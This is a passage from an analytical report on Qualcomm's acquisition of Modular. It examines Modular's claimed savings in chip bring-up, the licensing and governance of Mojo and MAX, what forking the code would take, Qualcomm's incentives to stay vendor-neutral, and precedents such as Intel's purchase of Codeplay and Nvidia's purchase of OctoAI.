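Modular wrote that adding each of the new accelerators took a tenth or less of the effort "traditionally required to enable new AI hardware", but it didn't give engineer-months for its own work or for the traditional approach. NAND Research reported the same reduction, but relative to earlier versions of Modular's own platform. Modular's claim implies that a chipmaker could avoid most of the cost of building its own software, while NAND Research's implies that Modular now needs a tenth or less of the effort it once needed, perhaps for its first work on AMD GPUs.

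If HTEC had four engineers working for four months, it used roughly 16 engineer-months. For Modular's version to be right, the traditional way would have to take at least 160, or about 13 engineers working for a year. That is quite believable for a new compiler, kernels, modelling framework and server. Google and Meta worked for more than a year on TorchTPU alone, and they could build on Google's existing compiler.

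But the two sides of this comparison may not cover the same work. A traditional estimate would normally include the time needed to make the chip fast and reliable enough for customers, and Modular hadn't put any of the new accelerators into production when it made the claim. Tuning GPT-2 on the Cloud AI 100 took much longer than getting it to run, so an estimate that ended at the first working model would leave out most of the effort.

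Modular's heavy use of AI agents probably also accounts for part of the saving. A chipmaker building its own software in 2026 could use the same kind of agents, so a comparison with how teams worked a few years ago overstates the contribution of Modular's platform.

The claim also leaves out the four years that Modular spent on the parts every chip shares. That omission is fair for a chipmaker deciding whether to use the platform now, since those parts already exist. A tenfold saving seems plausible for getting a first model running on a new chip, but Modular hasn't yet given evidence of a similar saving for the rest of the work.

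### Whether Trainium and TPUs have reached production

The new accelerators very probably had not reached production in Modular Cloud by early November 2026. In August, Modular promised to bring them into production and offer them through its cloud "over the coming months". None of the post titles that Plushcap lists between then and 4 November announces such a service. The October release of MAX's source also supports this conclusion. It left out the TPU code, and Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* described its hardware support as covering CPUs and GPUs.

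This isn't conclusive, because customers of a cloud service usually don't see which chip runs a model, and Modular could move some traffic to TPUs without telling anyone. But it would have little reason to hide it, since running customers' models on Google's or Amazon's chips would be its best advertisement yet.

The Cloud AI 100 is slightly further along. Reyes and colleagues wrote in August that their software was already "serving tokens in Modular cloud", but on the same day Modular still listed the chip among those it had not yet brought into production. The chip was most likely handling tests or a small amount of traffic.

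### Snapdragon and Windows

Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips for phones, laptops and other devices each combine a CPU, a GPU and an NPU. At the August conference, Modular presented Snapdragon as one of the chips on which a developer could run a model at a desk before moving to a data centre, according to ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026). This was still a goal when Lattner spoke at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii on 23 September, as the company had only started extending the stack to Snapdragon, 안 (2026) reported in *퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대* for the Korean news site iNews24. The report gives no release date and doesn't name a first chip.

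Some of the work on the Cloud AI 100 should carry over to Snapdragon's NPU, because both belong to the Hexagon family. The compiler already produces Hexagon code, and many of the simple operations may need little change. The heavy kernels are less likely to transfer well. A laptop chip shares its memory with the rest of the machine and runs on a battery, so the fastest kernel for a server card may be a poor choice for it.

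Lattner also said in the talk that the stack supports chips from six major hardware companies. He may have meant Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon, Google and Qualcomm. If so, the count includes Amazon and Google, whose chips were still in bring-up a month earlier.

Windows matters to this plan because most Snapdragon laptops run it. Mojo has worked on macOS and Linux for years, but Windows users have had to run it through WSL, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux programs inside Windows. Modular announced in August that it was developing a native version with Microsoft's Windows team, and Lattner repeated this in Hawaii, but neither account gives a date.

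A native version would also help Windows users with Nvidia or AMD graphics cards, so Qualcomm's rivals could benefit. But the August announcement promises native Windows support only for Mojo and doesn't mention MAX. A developer might therefore be able to write kernels on a Windows laptop well before they can serve a model there without WSL.

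## What is open, what is only readable, and who decides

If Modular is slow to support a chip, the chip's maker could try to do the work itself, much as HTEC did for Google's TPU. It needs no permission to do this in Mojo, because the language and its compiler became open source in August 2026. MAX comes with more conditions. Modular, which Qualcomm owns, decides what goes into the official version of both.

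### Copying the code and controlling it

An open source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, including to compete with its owner. Anyone can also read source-available code, but its licence may restrict how they use or redistribute it. The difference matters to a company that wants to sell something based on the code, but a developer who only wants to find out why a program crashed may never notice it.

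Open governance means people outside the owning company share in decisions about a project, under published rules. A project can be open source without it. Anyone may copy and modify Mojo, but only Modular can add those changes to the official version.

MAX has two columns in the table because Modular published different parts of it under different licences. The runtime manages memory and launches work while a model runs, and the chip backends connect MAX to each type of chip.

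| | Mojo | MAX: kernels, models, server, Python interface | MAX: graph compiler, runtime, chip backends | Modular Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | Apache 2.0 | MAX License | Terms of use for a service |
| Right to modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to sell | Yes, even in competing products | Yes, even in competing products | Yes, in commercial products; probably with limits on rival versions of MAX | Customers can sell products that use the service |
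| Outside contributions | Standard library since 2024, compiler since September 2026 | At least bug fixes | Bug fixes since October 2026 | None |
| Who decides | Modular, under Qualcomm | Modular, under Qualcomm | Modular, under Qualcomm | Modular, under Qualcomm |

Modular Cloud is a hosted service covered by Modular's *Terms of Use*, which the company revised the day before the service opened to the public. A customer who dislikes a change can leave fairly easily, because other hosts serve many of the same models and accept requests in the same format. Leaving is harder for a company that has written its own kernels in Mojo or built a product around MAX, so the licences for Mojo and MAX matter more.

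### How the licences loosened

The first part of Mojo that Modular opened was the standard library, the code that programs use for basic things such as text and lists. In March 2024, Modular published it under the Apache 2.0 license with its revision history and invited outsiders to propose changes. The compiler stayed closed, so people could improve the library but still needed Modular's compiler to run it.

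Everything else came under Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License*, from August 2024, which let people use the software free of charge but not modify it. It also banned "Competitive Activity", which included selling AI training, inference or hosting to other companies without permission. The ban covered any application written in Mojo, so a company could break it even with code that was entirely its own. Modular exempted internal software and promised that a product would stay legal if Modular later entered the same market.

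Modular also barred applications from running on hardware that MAX did not expressly support. A company developing its own chip had to ask in writing for an exception, which Modular could refuse "in its sole discretion". A chip startup therefore had to reveal its interest to a company that worked with its competitors.

Modular acknowledged in *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo* (2025) that users had found these terms restrictive and confusing. From April 2025, research, hobby and other non-commercial projects could use any number of devices. Commercial services in production could use any number of CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and up to eight other accelerators, for free. To use more than eight of these other accelerators, the customer had to make an arrangement with Modular.

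The cap of eight GPUs usually amounts to one server. A company running a service on 64 Nvidia GPUs paid Modular nothing, but it needed a further agreement to move to 64 AMD GPUs. The cap added an unknown fee to the cost of leaving Nvidia, which Modular's software was meant to reduce. It affected few people at first because Modular did not yet support other accelerators, but it became an obstacle when AMD support arrived that June.

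Modular probably did this because it wanted to reach Nvidia's many users and hoped to earn money from everyone else. In its May 2025 release, Modular wrote that larger uses on other platforms required "agreements with platform vendors", which suggests it expected chipmakers to pay.

On Modular's forum, in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification*, the user qdaicho objected to the cap and asked whether it had any technical basis and what would happen to someone who exceeded it. Modular replied only that it was working on the matter. A version of the licence dated March 2026 answers part of the question by making customers responsible for counting their own devices. It kept the cap and the rule about custom chips, and also required commercial users to notify Modular within 30 days of going into production and to display "Powered by Modular".

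The March 2026 licence no longer contained the ban on competitive activity, though not every user knew what the terms allowed. In the forum thread *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*, a reply told a newcomer that nobody could offer AI inference services built with Mojo or MAX. The reply also mentions the eight-device cap, so it describes the terms of April 2025 or later. Either Modular dropped the ban later, or the reply was wrong.

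Meanwhile, Modular was opening more of the code. It published the kernels in May 2025, and models and serving software the same year. In November, it announced that the whole Python interface to MAX was open, with the profiler and the link to PyTorch among the last pieces released (Modular, *Open-sourcing all of the MAX Python API*, 2025). By then an outsider could read and change nearly everything that a model developer normally touches, but running any of it still required the closed Mojo compiler and MAX's closed graph compiler, runtime and chip backends.

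Modular opened the Mojo compiler and its tools on 18 August 2026, three weeks after Qualcomm completed the purchase. On the same day, it removed the MAX licence's device limits, which had penalised Qualcomm's rivals. The graph compiler, the runtime and the backends for CPUs and for Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs followed on 22 October, under the new MAX License. The code thus became considerably more open in the three months after the purchase. Modular might have opened it without Qualcomm, since it had been opening its code in stages for two years, but Qualcomm at least did not stop it.

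### What Apache 2.0 grants

Apache 2.0 is one of the most common open source licences, and it lets anyone use the code, change it, sell the result and keep their changes secret. A company that passes the code on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed.

Compilers often copy small parts of their own libraries into the programs they produce, so under these conditions every app written in Mojo might have to carry Modular's licence and notices. The LLVM exceptions remove this duty for compiled programs. FOSS Force explains them as meaning that such programs don't need an open source licence, but ordinary Apache 2.0 doesn't require one either. The exceptions also deal with a possible conflict between Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL, another widely used open source licence.

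The patent clause matters more than usual here because Qualcomm has long earned much of its profit from licensing patents. Permission to copy code doesn't protect a user from a claim that the code uses somebody's patented invention. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code therefore also grants a free licence to any of their patents that the contribution would necessarily infringe, alone or in combination with the software they added it to.

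Suppose Qualcomm holds a patent on a way of ordering memory loads, and the Mojo compiler that Modular published uses it. The patent clause in Mojo's licence lets everyone who uses that compiler use the method. The clause gives no protection if an outsider adds a different method to a copy of Mojo, and Qualcomm has patented that method without ever contributing it. It also doesn't protect a rival chipmaker from Qualcomm's patents on circuits in its accelerator merely because the accelerator runs programs written in Mojo.

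It is not entirely clear whose patents the clause covers. Modular publishes the code, but Qualcomm probably owns the more valuable patents. Apache 2.0 defines a legal entity to include the companies that control it, which is a good argument that the grant covers Qualcomm's patents. But the license defines the licensor less precisely, so a cautious rival might want Qualcomm to confirm in writing that its patents are included.

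Anyone who sues, claiming that the software infringes their patents, loses the patent licence. If AMD sued Qualcomm claiming that the Mojo compiler used an AMD patent, AMD would lose its patent licence for Mojo but could still copy the code. A lawsuit about phone modems would not affect the patent licence. Under the March 2026 community licence, Modular could terminate the agreement with a customer that took any legal action against Modular.

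### What Qualcomm keeps

Code released under an Apache licence keeps that licence permanently, whatever the company that released it does later. McDermott (2026) makes this point in *How Antfly learned to stop worrying and love Apache 2.0*, when explaining why Antfly, the database company he runs, adopted the licence in October.

Modular could release a future version of Mojo, such as 1.5, under a restrictive licence or without publishing its source. That version could include code that outsiders had contributed under Apache 2.0, because the licence allows anyone to put that code into a closed product. McDermott names Elastic in 2021, HashiCorp in 2023 and Redis in 2024 as companies that changed their terms in this way. Elastic is the closest precedent for Mojo, since its software had also been under Apache 2.0.

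Modular also keeps the names. Apache 2.0 lets people say where their code came from, but doesn't let them use the original owner's trademarks for their own product. Under its trademark policy, Modular may revoke permission to use "Mojo" and "MAX" at any time and for any reason. The policy dates from 2024 and refers to the older licence, though it was still on the company's website after the October release. Developers of an independent version of Mojo would need a new name and would have to persuade users that theirs was the real successor. Debian, a version of Linux, similarly had to ship the Firefox browser as "Iceweasel" for ten years because of a trademark dispute.

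Control of the roadmap is probably the most valuable thing Qualcomm keeps. Through Modular, Qualcomm decides which chips get tuned kernels first, which functions become stable and when Mojo 2.0 will break older code. A company can keep its own copy of Mojo with different priorities, but every official release will make that copy a little harder to maintain.

### The MAX License

The October terms are far more permissive than the earlier ones. Modular says anyone may use, modify and extend MAX, and distribute commercial products built with it, without fees or royalties.

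Modular calls the newly published parts "source available" but calls Mojo "open source", so the licence for those parts very likely restricts something that an open source licence would have to allow. Modular says it wrote its own licence because MAX would fail at its purpose if every platform developed an "incompatible version". Lattner had described such a split in the history of MLIR, where companies built private systems on a shared toolkit. The concern is reasonable, but a rule against incompatible versions would also make it harder to leave Qualcomm.

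It is unclear whether the general permission to build products covers selling a hosting service that competes with Modular Cloud. Source-available licences often forbid this. Antfly's former licence, for example, let users read, change and run the database but not build a business on reselling it. Modular seems to have dropped its own ban on competing services by March 2026, and a new ban would reverse that change. But Modular now has a public cloud service to protect, which it didn't have then, so a hosting company has reason to check the licence on this point before building on MAX.

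Any limit would most likely apply to redistribution. Including MAX in a commercial product is clearly acceptable, but publishing a modified version for others to build on would be much closer to the fragmentation Modular wants to prevent.

The change is large for chip backends. A company with a custom chip used to need Modular's consent before running an application on it. Modular now invites such companies to bring up MAX on their own accelerators, using the published code for Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips as a reference. But a chipmaker that writes a backend also has to get it to customers, either by persuading Modular to include it in the official release or by shipping its own copy of MAX. Modular controls the first option, and the second depends on the redistribution terms. The chipmaker's lawyers will probably want to settle what those terms allow before its engineers start work.

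MAX's licence may change again. Modular expects its approach to "continue evolving", as it did with Mojo, which went from closed to open source. A full opening of MAX is therefore plausible, though Modular hasn't promised one.

### Outside contributions

Modular opened the Mojo compiler in August but wasn't ready to accept outside changes. In *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026), it said it aimed to start accepting them by the end of the year and gave AI coding as a reason for caution, presumably because reviewers might receive more machine-written changes than they could check. It began accepting changes to the compiler ahead of that target, on 17 September, with Mojo 1.1.

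At the same time, Modular moved its internal list of compiler problems to public trackers on GitHub, Linuxiac reported. Outsiders can now see which faults Modular already knows about, so they are less likely to work on something an employee has already fixed.

Modular has been more cautious with MAX, accepting only bug fixes at first and planning to accept other changes over time. A backend for a new chip is much more than a bug fix, so chipmakers will probably need a separate agreement to get one into the official version. HTEC's TPU work went in through this kind of cooperation.

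Accepting outside contributions to Mojo doesn't give contributors control over it. If an AMD engineer writes a change to the Mojo compiler that speeds up AMD's next GPU but makes the code harder to maintain, Modular's reviewers may refuse it for that reason. They may well be right, but AMD has no vote on whether the decision was fair. AMD can keep the change in its own copy of Mojo, but has to reapply and test it with every release. If that took one engineer three days per release and Modular published ten releases a year, it would take about six working weeks a year. AMD could easily manage this for one change, but for fifty it would need a team of about six.

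Modular defends central control of the language because it believes that "small and tight-knit design teams" produce better languages than committees do. Many successful languages began with such teams, and a committee of competing chipmakers might agree on very little. The argument is less convincing for decisions about hardware support, where the chipmakers' interests differ and one of them owns the team. Some developers have called for an independent foundation for this reason.

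### What the alliance would let members decide

Modular's answer so far is an alliance programme for chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre operators and companies that make AI models. In August, it said members would have a "direct role" in integrating MAX and optimising it for their platforms, and would help shape its direction. In October, it promised to launch the programme within a few months. Plushcap's list of Modular's posts in late November included no launch announcement.

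Integration and optimisation work is useful to a chipmaker, but it mostly benefits MAX. The promise to help shape the platform's direction could mean anything from a yearly meeting to a vote on each release. Modular's August announcement mentions no votes, seats or vetoes. Until Modular publishes rules, the alliance is best seen as a plan for partnerships.

Modular's website describes the programme as "LLVM, but for AI", which sets a high standard. Engineers from many competing companies can approve changes to LLVM, and a non-profit foundation supports the project. A comparable arrangement for MAX would let engineers from AMD or Google approve changes to the code for their own chips. It would also need a way to settle disputes without giving Qualcomm the final word. Members could get the approval rights fairly easily, because Modular could grant them while keeping control of the shared parts.

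### If Qualcomm stopped publishing tomorrow

A good way to test how much independence the licences provide is to imagine that Modular's public repository and downloads disappear tomorrow, and that all further work on Mojo and MAX is private. Nothing suggests that Qualcomm plans to stop publishing code.

Anyone with a copy of the repository could immediately start a fork, an independent version of Mojo developed from that copy. They could build the compiler with a single command and run the standard library's tests on it. They would have the same rights to the kernels, the models, the server and the Python interface. Mojo relies on LLVM and MLIR, which Qualcomm doesn't control. The build command may download some of what it needs, so the fork's maintainers would have to host any files that came from Modular's servers. They would also need a new name for the language.

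MAX would be harder to continue. People would still have the source of the graph compiler, the runtime and the existing backends, but the MAX License determines whether they could publish an improved version. If it allowed this, the fork would have a complete system for CPUs and for Nvidia, AMD and Apple GPUs. Otherwise, they would have to write replacements for all three parts. Engineers who had studied MAX's source closely might be a poor choice for this work, because Qualcomm could accuse them of copying it.

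A restriction on MAX would probably also affect people who only write GPU kernels. Since version 1.0, some of Mojo's functions for programming accelerators have been in a MAX package. The functions may be open source, but a kernel still needs a runtime to launch it. The easiest way around such a restriction might be to drop MAX's upper layers and call Mojo kernels from PyTorch, which already has a large community.

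Existing customers would be better off than the fork's developers, at least for a while, because their installed software would keep running. The March 2026 licence expressly let them use a discontinued version forever for free, though not resell or redistribute it. A company that depends on MAX should check whether the new licence has a similar term.

In August, developers who wanted to customise MAX's kernels or models still needed a Mojo compiler built by Modular, even though they could now build their own. Modular didn't explain why. If this were still true when Qualcomm stopped publishing, people working on MAX would depend on the last compiler they had downloaded. It would still work on existing chips, but they couldn't fix its faults or add support for a new chip. The October release may have removed the requirement, since it published the closed parts of MAX that were the most obvious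 reason for it. Anyone planning a fork should first test this by building MAX with a compiler made from source.

Modular had not released its support for TPUs or Qualcomm's Dragonfly chips by late October, so developers of a fork would also have to write their own. A small team might be able to add TPU support, as HTEC did, but HTEC had Modular's help.

A fork's greatest loss would be Modular's people. Some of the company's executives must stay for four years to keep their shares, so they are unlikely to join a fork soon. Twenty outside engineers could probably keep the existing code working, but they would struggle to tune kernels for each new GPU from Nvidia and AMD, and they would need regular access to all of those chips for testing.

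Forks of other companies' software have survived when large companies paid for them. After Elastic changed its licence, Amazon started OpenSearch from the last open version of Elasticsearch. Several companies supported similar forks of HashiCorp's Terraform (OpenTofu) and Redis (Valkey). AMD or a large cloud provider could do the same for Mojo, and it might cost less now than it cost Amazon in 2021. McDermott argues that coding agents now let a well-funded team reproduce infrastructure software much faster, and that restrictive licences therefore protect their owners less. But McDermott was writing about databases, and kernels that have to run near a chip's top speed may be harder to reproduce.

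If Qualcomm suddenly stopped publishing Mojo, its rivals would have a clear reason to fund a fork together. Responding would be harder if Qualcomm kept publishing Mojo but released support for their chips a few months later each year, because no single delay would seem to justify the cost of a fork.

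## Can a chipmaker run a neutral platform?

Vendor neutrality means treating competing makers' chips alike. For a platform such as Modular's, it has three parts:

- Continued support: the software keeps running on rivals' chips, including new ones.
- Equal effort: engineers tune the software for a chip according to how much customers want it, whoever makes it.
- Equal access: every chipmaker learns about planned changes at the same time and has the same say in them. Any secrets it shares with the platform's engineers stay away from competing chip designers.

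Equal effort across chips doesn't mean spending the same number of hours on each. Even an independent Modular would spend more time on Nvidia's GPUs than on a games console's processor, because far more of its customers use Nvidia's GPUs.

A platform can continue to support a rival's chips without giving them equal effort or equal access. Suppose Modular released tuned kernels for each Qualcomm accelerator on launch day, but took nine months to release them for each AMD accelerator. Suppose also that a customer can rent the AMD chip for 40% less per hour than an Nvidia GPU, and that it runs at 95% of the Nvidia GPU's speed with tuned kernels but 70% with untuned ones. A job on the AMD chip would then cost 37% less than on the Nvidia GPU with tuned kernels, but only 14% less without them. AMD would lose most of its price advantage for nine months, even though Qualcomm could truthfully say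 that its platform supported AMD.

### What Qualcomm plans to sell

At its investor day in June, Qualcomm (2026) presented four kinds of data-centre product, which it expects to start generating revenue at different times. Its fiscal years end in late September.

| Fiscal year | New source of revenue | Data-centre revenue target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Data connections, from the Alphawave purchase | None given |
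| 2027 | Custom chips, then AI accelerators late in the year | $5 billion |
| 2028 | CPUs, in the second half | None given |
| 2029 | All four together | $15 billion |

For comparison, Qualcomm's total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $43.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. The company needs the new business to succeed. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that Apple, a large customer, is replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. Qualcomm still kept its $5 billion target for fiscal 2027 when it published its fiscal 2026 results in November.

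Most of the $5 billion should come from custom chips, which Qualcomm helps cloud companies design and get manufactured for their own data centres. Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, told investors that two very large cloud companies would each spend more than $1 billion on such chips that year. Qualcomm can therefore make money from chips that do the same work as its own accelerators.

Amazon may be one of the two. In September, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of custom chips, mainly for AI inference, and on optical links for Amazon's data centres. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026) reports that Amazon will also get a warrant to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. Using the whole warrant would cost Amazon about $4 billion, and each $10 rise in the share price above $161.26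 would add $250 million to the warrant's value.

The announcement mentions neither Trainium nor Modular, but the deal makes Modular less likely to neglect Amazon's chips, because Qualcomm would risk annoying a customer that could bring it billions of dollars. Qualcomm has no comparable reason to make sure AMD's chips are well supported. Modular's platform could therefore end up supporting the chips of Qualcomm's business partners better than everyone else's. It would not be neutral then, even if Qualcomm's own accelerators got no special treatment.

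Those accelerators will arrive once a year. Qualcomm (2026) announced on its investor day that customers will get early samples of the AI250 in mid-2027 and the AI300 in 2028. Both place computing circuits directly beneath stacks of memory to shorten the distance data travels. Qualcomm expects the AI250 to have 18 times the effective memory bandwidth of the AI200. A change that large will probably require new kernels, which would mean a lot of work for Modular's engineers in 2027.

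### Why Qualcomm might stay neutral

The argument for neutrality relies on Qualcomm's self-interest:

1. Qualcomm sells few data-centre accelerators and doesn't expect large sales of them before late 2027.
2. Developers do most of their work on other companies' chips.
3. Developers won't adopt software that runs badly on the chips they use.
4. Qualcomm needs developers to adopt Modular's software, because that makes its own accelerators easier to try.

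If all four are true, dropping rivals' chips would cost Qualcomm the developers it bought Modular to reach.

The first premise is the best supported. Qualcomm's data-centre business is still tiny, and much of its revenue comes from Alphawave's connectivity products rather than accelerators. If Modular had switched to supporting only Qualcomm chips in August, it would have had almost nobody to sell to for a year or more.

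The second premise is also well supported. ABI Research, an analyst firm, says that developers build nearly all of today's models and applications with CUDA. But this mainly gives Qualcomm a reason to keep supporting Nvidia. Customers who want to leave Nvidia need to be able to run Modular's software on Nvidia's GPUs before they compare other chips. Deutscher suggested that Qualcomm may sell more chips if it makes this switch easier. When those customers compare chips, Qualcomm competes with AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Qualcomm therefore has a stronger interest in good Nvidia support than in good AMD support, even though Nvidia is the company it most wants to take customers from.

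Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, said that cloud customers already have to deal with three to five software stacks. A stack that only worked on Qualcomm's chips would add another. CUDA's success shows that some developers accept software tied to one maker, but they do so because that maker's chips are already popular. Qualcomm can't count on such popularity in data centres.

The fourth premise is harder to check from outside. Qualcomm's decision to let Modular give away the Mojo compiler suggests that it wants others to adopt Mojo, and not only to have Modular's engineers write better software for Dragonfly. NAND Research interprets the decision as a bet that wide adoption is worth more than short-term income from the software.

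Amon's public statements fit this reading. He suggested to investors that Qualcomm's role might be to "support everyone", and he bet that "open horizontal systems will win". A horizontal platform runs on many companies' products, while a vertical one comes from a single company that supplies the chips, the software and everything between them. At the same event, Lattner described Qualcomm as "a full-stack vertical AI solution company" a few sentences after promising an open platform. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Qualcomm could sell complete systems of its own and let others use the software, but doing both would give Modular's engineers conflicting priorities.

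Amon also hoped for an "Android moment", or even a Linux one. Modular's present arrangements are much closer to Android's, which isn't entirely reassuring. Google owns Android, publishes much of the code and supports phones from many makers, but its own Pixel phones usually get new versions first. Linux belongs to no single chipmaker, and engineers from competing companies maintain the parts that affect their own hardware.

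The argument gives strong reason to expect continued support, at least on Nvidia's GPUs, but much less reason to expect equal effort or access. Most developers would notice if MAX stopped working on AMD's GPUs, but few would know if a new AMD kernel arrived four months later than it could have.

### Why Qualcomm might favour its own chips

Qualcomm earns most of its money from chips. In the June quarter, it had revenue of $8.5 billion from chips and $1.3 billion from licensing (Qualcomm, 2026). Its long-term targets are operating margins of 30% on chips and 70% on licensing, and at those margins chips would provide about three-quarters of the two businesses' operating profit. Qualcomm would also need about $10 billion of extra chip sales at a 30% margin to earn back the $3.1 billion it paid for Modular, unless Modular Cloud earned part of it. Palkhiwala told investors that Qualcomm judges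 a possible acquisition by asking, "How do you help me accelerate something that I'm planning to do anyways?", and gave Modular as a good example.

A neutral platform could also help Qualcomm sell chips. A company that writes its kernels in Mojo for AMD's GPUs in 2026 can test a Dragonfly chip in 2028 with much less work than if it had written them in AMD's own language. Qualcomm doesn't need to win every such customer, because it is aiming for only a little over 5% of a market that it values at $1 trillion. This argument is convincing for the platform as a whole, but less so when a customer is choosing between an AMD chip and a Qualcomm chip for one large order, because Qualcomm's sales team would then want MAX to run faster on the Qualcomm chip.

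Another objection is that in June Qualcomm promised "day-zero" performance only for its own new hardware. Amon also announced a partnership with Hugging Face in which AI agents, combined with Modular's software, will prepare models for every family of Qualcomm chip without manual work. Good performance on a Dragonfly chip doesn't make an AMD chip slower, though, and Modular could offer any chipmaker launch-day support in return for early access to its design. But Qualcomm's chip designers and Modular's engineers now work for the same company and can talk whenever they like, while AMD has to negotiate an agreement first.

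The shortage of engineers is probably the most serious problem in the next two years. Modular's roughly 150 employees now have to support a new Dragonfly accelerator every year, Snapdragon chips and Windows, as well as everything they supported before. To use invented numbers, if 60 of them worked on kernels and compilers and Qualcomm's chips needed 25, that would leave 35 for all other vendors' chips. Support for AMD could then get worse even if nobody decided to favour Qualcomm. Fortune (2026) called the number of projects that Qualcomm's executives presented at the investor day "dizzying", so Modular will also compete for money and attention within Qualcomm.

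Qualcomm can address this by hiring, and when the purchase closed it promised to invest more in Modular. If it hired 25 more engineers in the example, the other chips would lose nothing. Outside firms such as HTEC can do part of the work, as they did for the TPU, and coding agents make each engineer more productive. Qualcomm has told investors that it expects operating expenses to fall from 23% of revenue to 19% or 20%, but it could still spend more than it does now if revenue grows as planned. A few dozen engineers would cost very little by Qualcomm's standards. Finding people who can write fast kernels would be harder, since every other chipmaker wants them too.

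Finally, to have tuned kernels ready on a chip's launch day, Modular's engineers need to know the chip's instructions, memory sizes and likely faults months in advance. A competitor could use the same information to adjust its prices, launch date or next design. An ordinary confidentiality agreement was probably enough for AMD while Modular was independent, but it may not be now.

The best reply to this objection is Qualcomm's custom-chip business. Tony Pialis, who runs the data-centre division, said Qualcomm takes its customers' specifications and helps them build their chips. Cloud companies already trust it with unreleased designs, and a leak from Modular could scare them away from a business Qualcomm expects to bring in billions of dollars next year. But those customers have contracts and chose to work with Qualcomm. AMD would be giving its secrets to a competitor in return for software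 support, which is a worse deal. Qualcomm could keep rivals' information from its chip designers by limiting who can see it, as companies often do. Any such rule would be hard to apply to Lattner, whose job also covers Qualcomm's own AI software.

A rival that doesn't trust these protections can write the code itself after its chip has launched, or use only information it is willing to make public. Mojo's licence allows this, but it is less clear whether MAX's does. Either approach would protect the rival's secrets, though the chip's users would probably have to wait longer for software support.

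### If Qualcomm gains a large share

The argument for neutrality depends on Qualcomm being small, so it should weaken if Qualcomm's plans succeed. How much it weakens depends on how many customers would leave if Qualcomm treated a rival badly.

Suppose 100 companies use Modular's software to choose an alternative to Nvidia, and five of them choose Qualcomm. If Modular delays its support for AMD, two more choose Qualcomm, but half of all the companies lose trust in the software and stop using it. If half of Qualcomm's seven customers are among those that leave, the delay leaves Qualcomm with three or four customers instead of five.

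Now suppose Qualcomm starts with 40 of the 100. The same delay brings it ten more, and only a tenth of those 50 leave, because many already own Qualcomm chips and have little reason to care about AMD. Qualcomm ends up with 45 customers, five more than before. The numbers are invented, but they show why a policy that is sensible for a small chipmaker can leave a large one with fewer customers than it could have had.

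Qualcomm's own targets would leave it with a small market share for years. Revenue of $15 billion in fiscal 2029 would be 1.5% of the $1 trillion market it described, and it hopes to pass 5% between 2031 and 2033. That market includes CPUs, connectivity and custom chips, so Qualcomm's share of inference accelerators alone could be larger. Even so, most developers would still be using other companies' chips, so Qualcomm would still have a reason to support them.

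Equal effort for other vendors' chips may be less secure after mid-2030, when the four-year condition on some executives' shares ends. Lattner and Davis will then be free to leave, shortly before Qualcomm expects to have a sizeable market share. They may be the people at Qualcomm who care most about neutrality, so a company that plans to use Mojo for ten years has to consider what their successors will want.

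Qualcomm's history with modems gives some idea of how it behaves when it has a large market share. The US Federal Trade Commission sued it in 2017, partly because it licensed essential patents to phone makers but refused to license them to rival modem makers. A district court ruled against Qualcomm in 2019, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2020, holding that antitrust law did not oblige it to license those rivals. Qualcomm had therefore treated rivals unequally without breaking antitrust law. A chipmaker treated badly this time would have more options, because it can copy Mojo, unlike the patented modem technology.

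### Four earlier purchases

Chipmakers have previously bought software that worked on their competitors' products. None of the four deals considered here closely matches Modular's, and they are too few to establish a rule, but they show some of the ways a promise of neutrality can turn out.

Intel's purchase of Codeplay is the closest precedent. Codeplay, a company in Edinburgh, made compilers for SYCL, an open standard for writing C++ programs that run on accelerators from different makers. When Intel announced the deal in June 2022, it said that Codeplay would operate as a subsidiary and keep its open approach. By the end of that year, Codeplay had released plug-ins that let Intel's SYCL compiler produce code for Nvidia's GPUs and, in a test version, AMD's. In 2023, Codeplay stopped supporting ComputeCpp, the compiler it had developed as an independent company, and concentrated on Intel's.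 That year, Intel, Qualcomm and other companies founded the UXL Foundation, an industry group that maintains a shared set of programming interfaces.

Like Qualcomm, Intel had a small share of the market for AI accelerators and wanted to attract developers who were using Nvidia's. It continued support as promised and expanded it. The treatment wasn't quite equal, because users had to install the Nvidia and AMD plug-ins separately, while support for Intel's chips came with the compiler. The main difference is that Intel didn't own SYCL. The Khronos Group, a standards body with many member companies, controls SYCL, and it has other compilers. Mojo has one official compiler, and Modular controls both that compiler and the language. Intel also never won much of the market, so its case doesn't show what a chipmaker does after its share grows.

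Nvidia's purchase of OctoAI in September 2024 went very differently. OctoAI began in 2019 as OctoML, and its founders included creators of TVM, an open-source compiler that prepares AI models for many kinds of chip. By 2024, it mainly sold a hosted service for running models, so it resembled Modular more closely than Codeplay did. Nvidia doesn't appear to have publicly promised to keep the service running or neutral. OctoAI told customers it would close the service by the end of October.

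TVM survived because it belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, not to OctoAI. Mojo has the same kind of licence but no foundation behind it. Customers of Modular Cloud have more protection than OctoAI's did, because Qualcomm has promised to continue the service and has opened it to the public since the purchase. Qualcomm also has different motives from Nvidia, which already had the developers and gained nothing by helping them use other chips. Still, OctoAI's customers had very little time to move, and that is a risk for anyone who relies on a hosted service from a company that has just changed owners.

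When Nvidia announced its purchase of SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, in December 2025, it promised to keep developing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software". Slurm assigns jobs to machines in large clusters. Many of the world's fastest supercomputers use it, including some with AMD's or Intel's chips.

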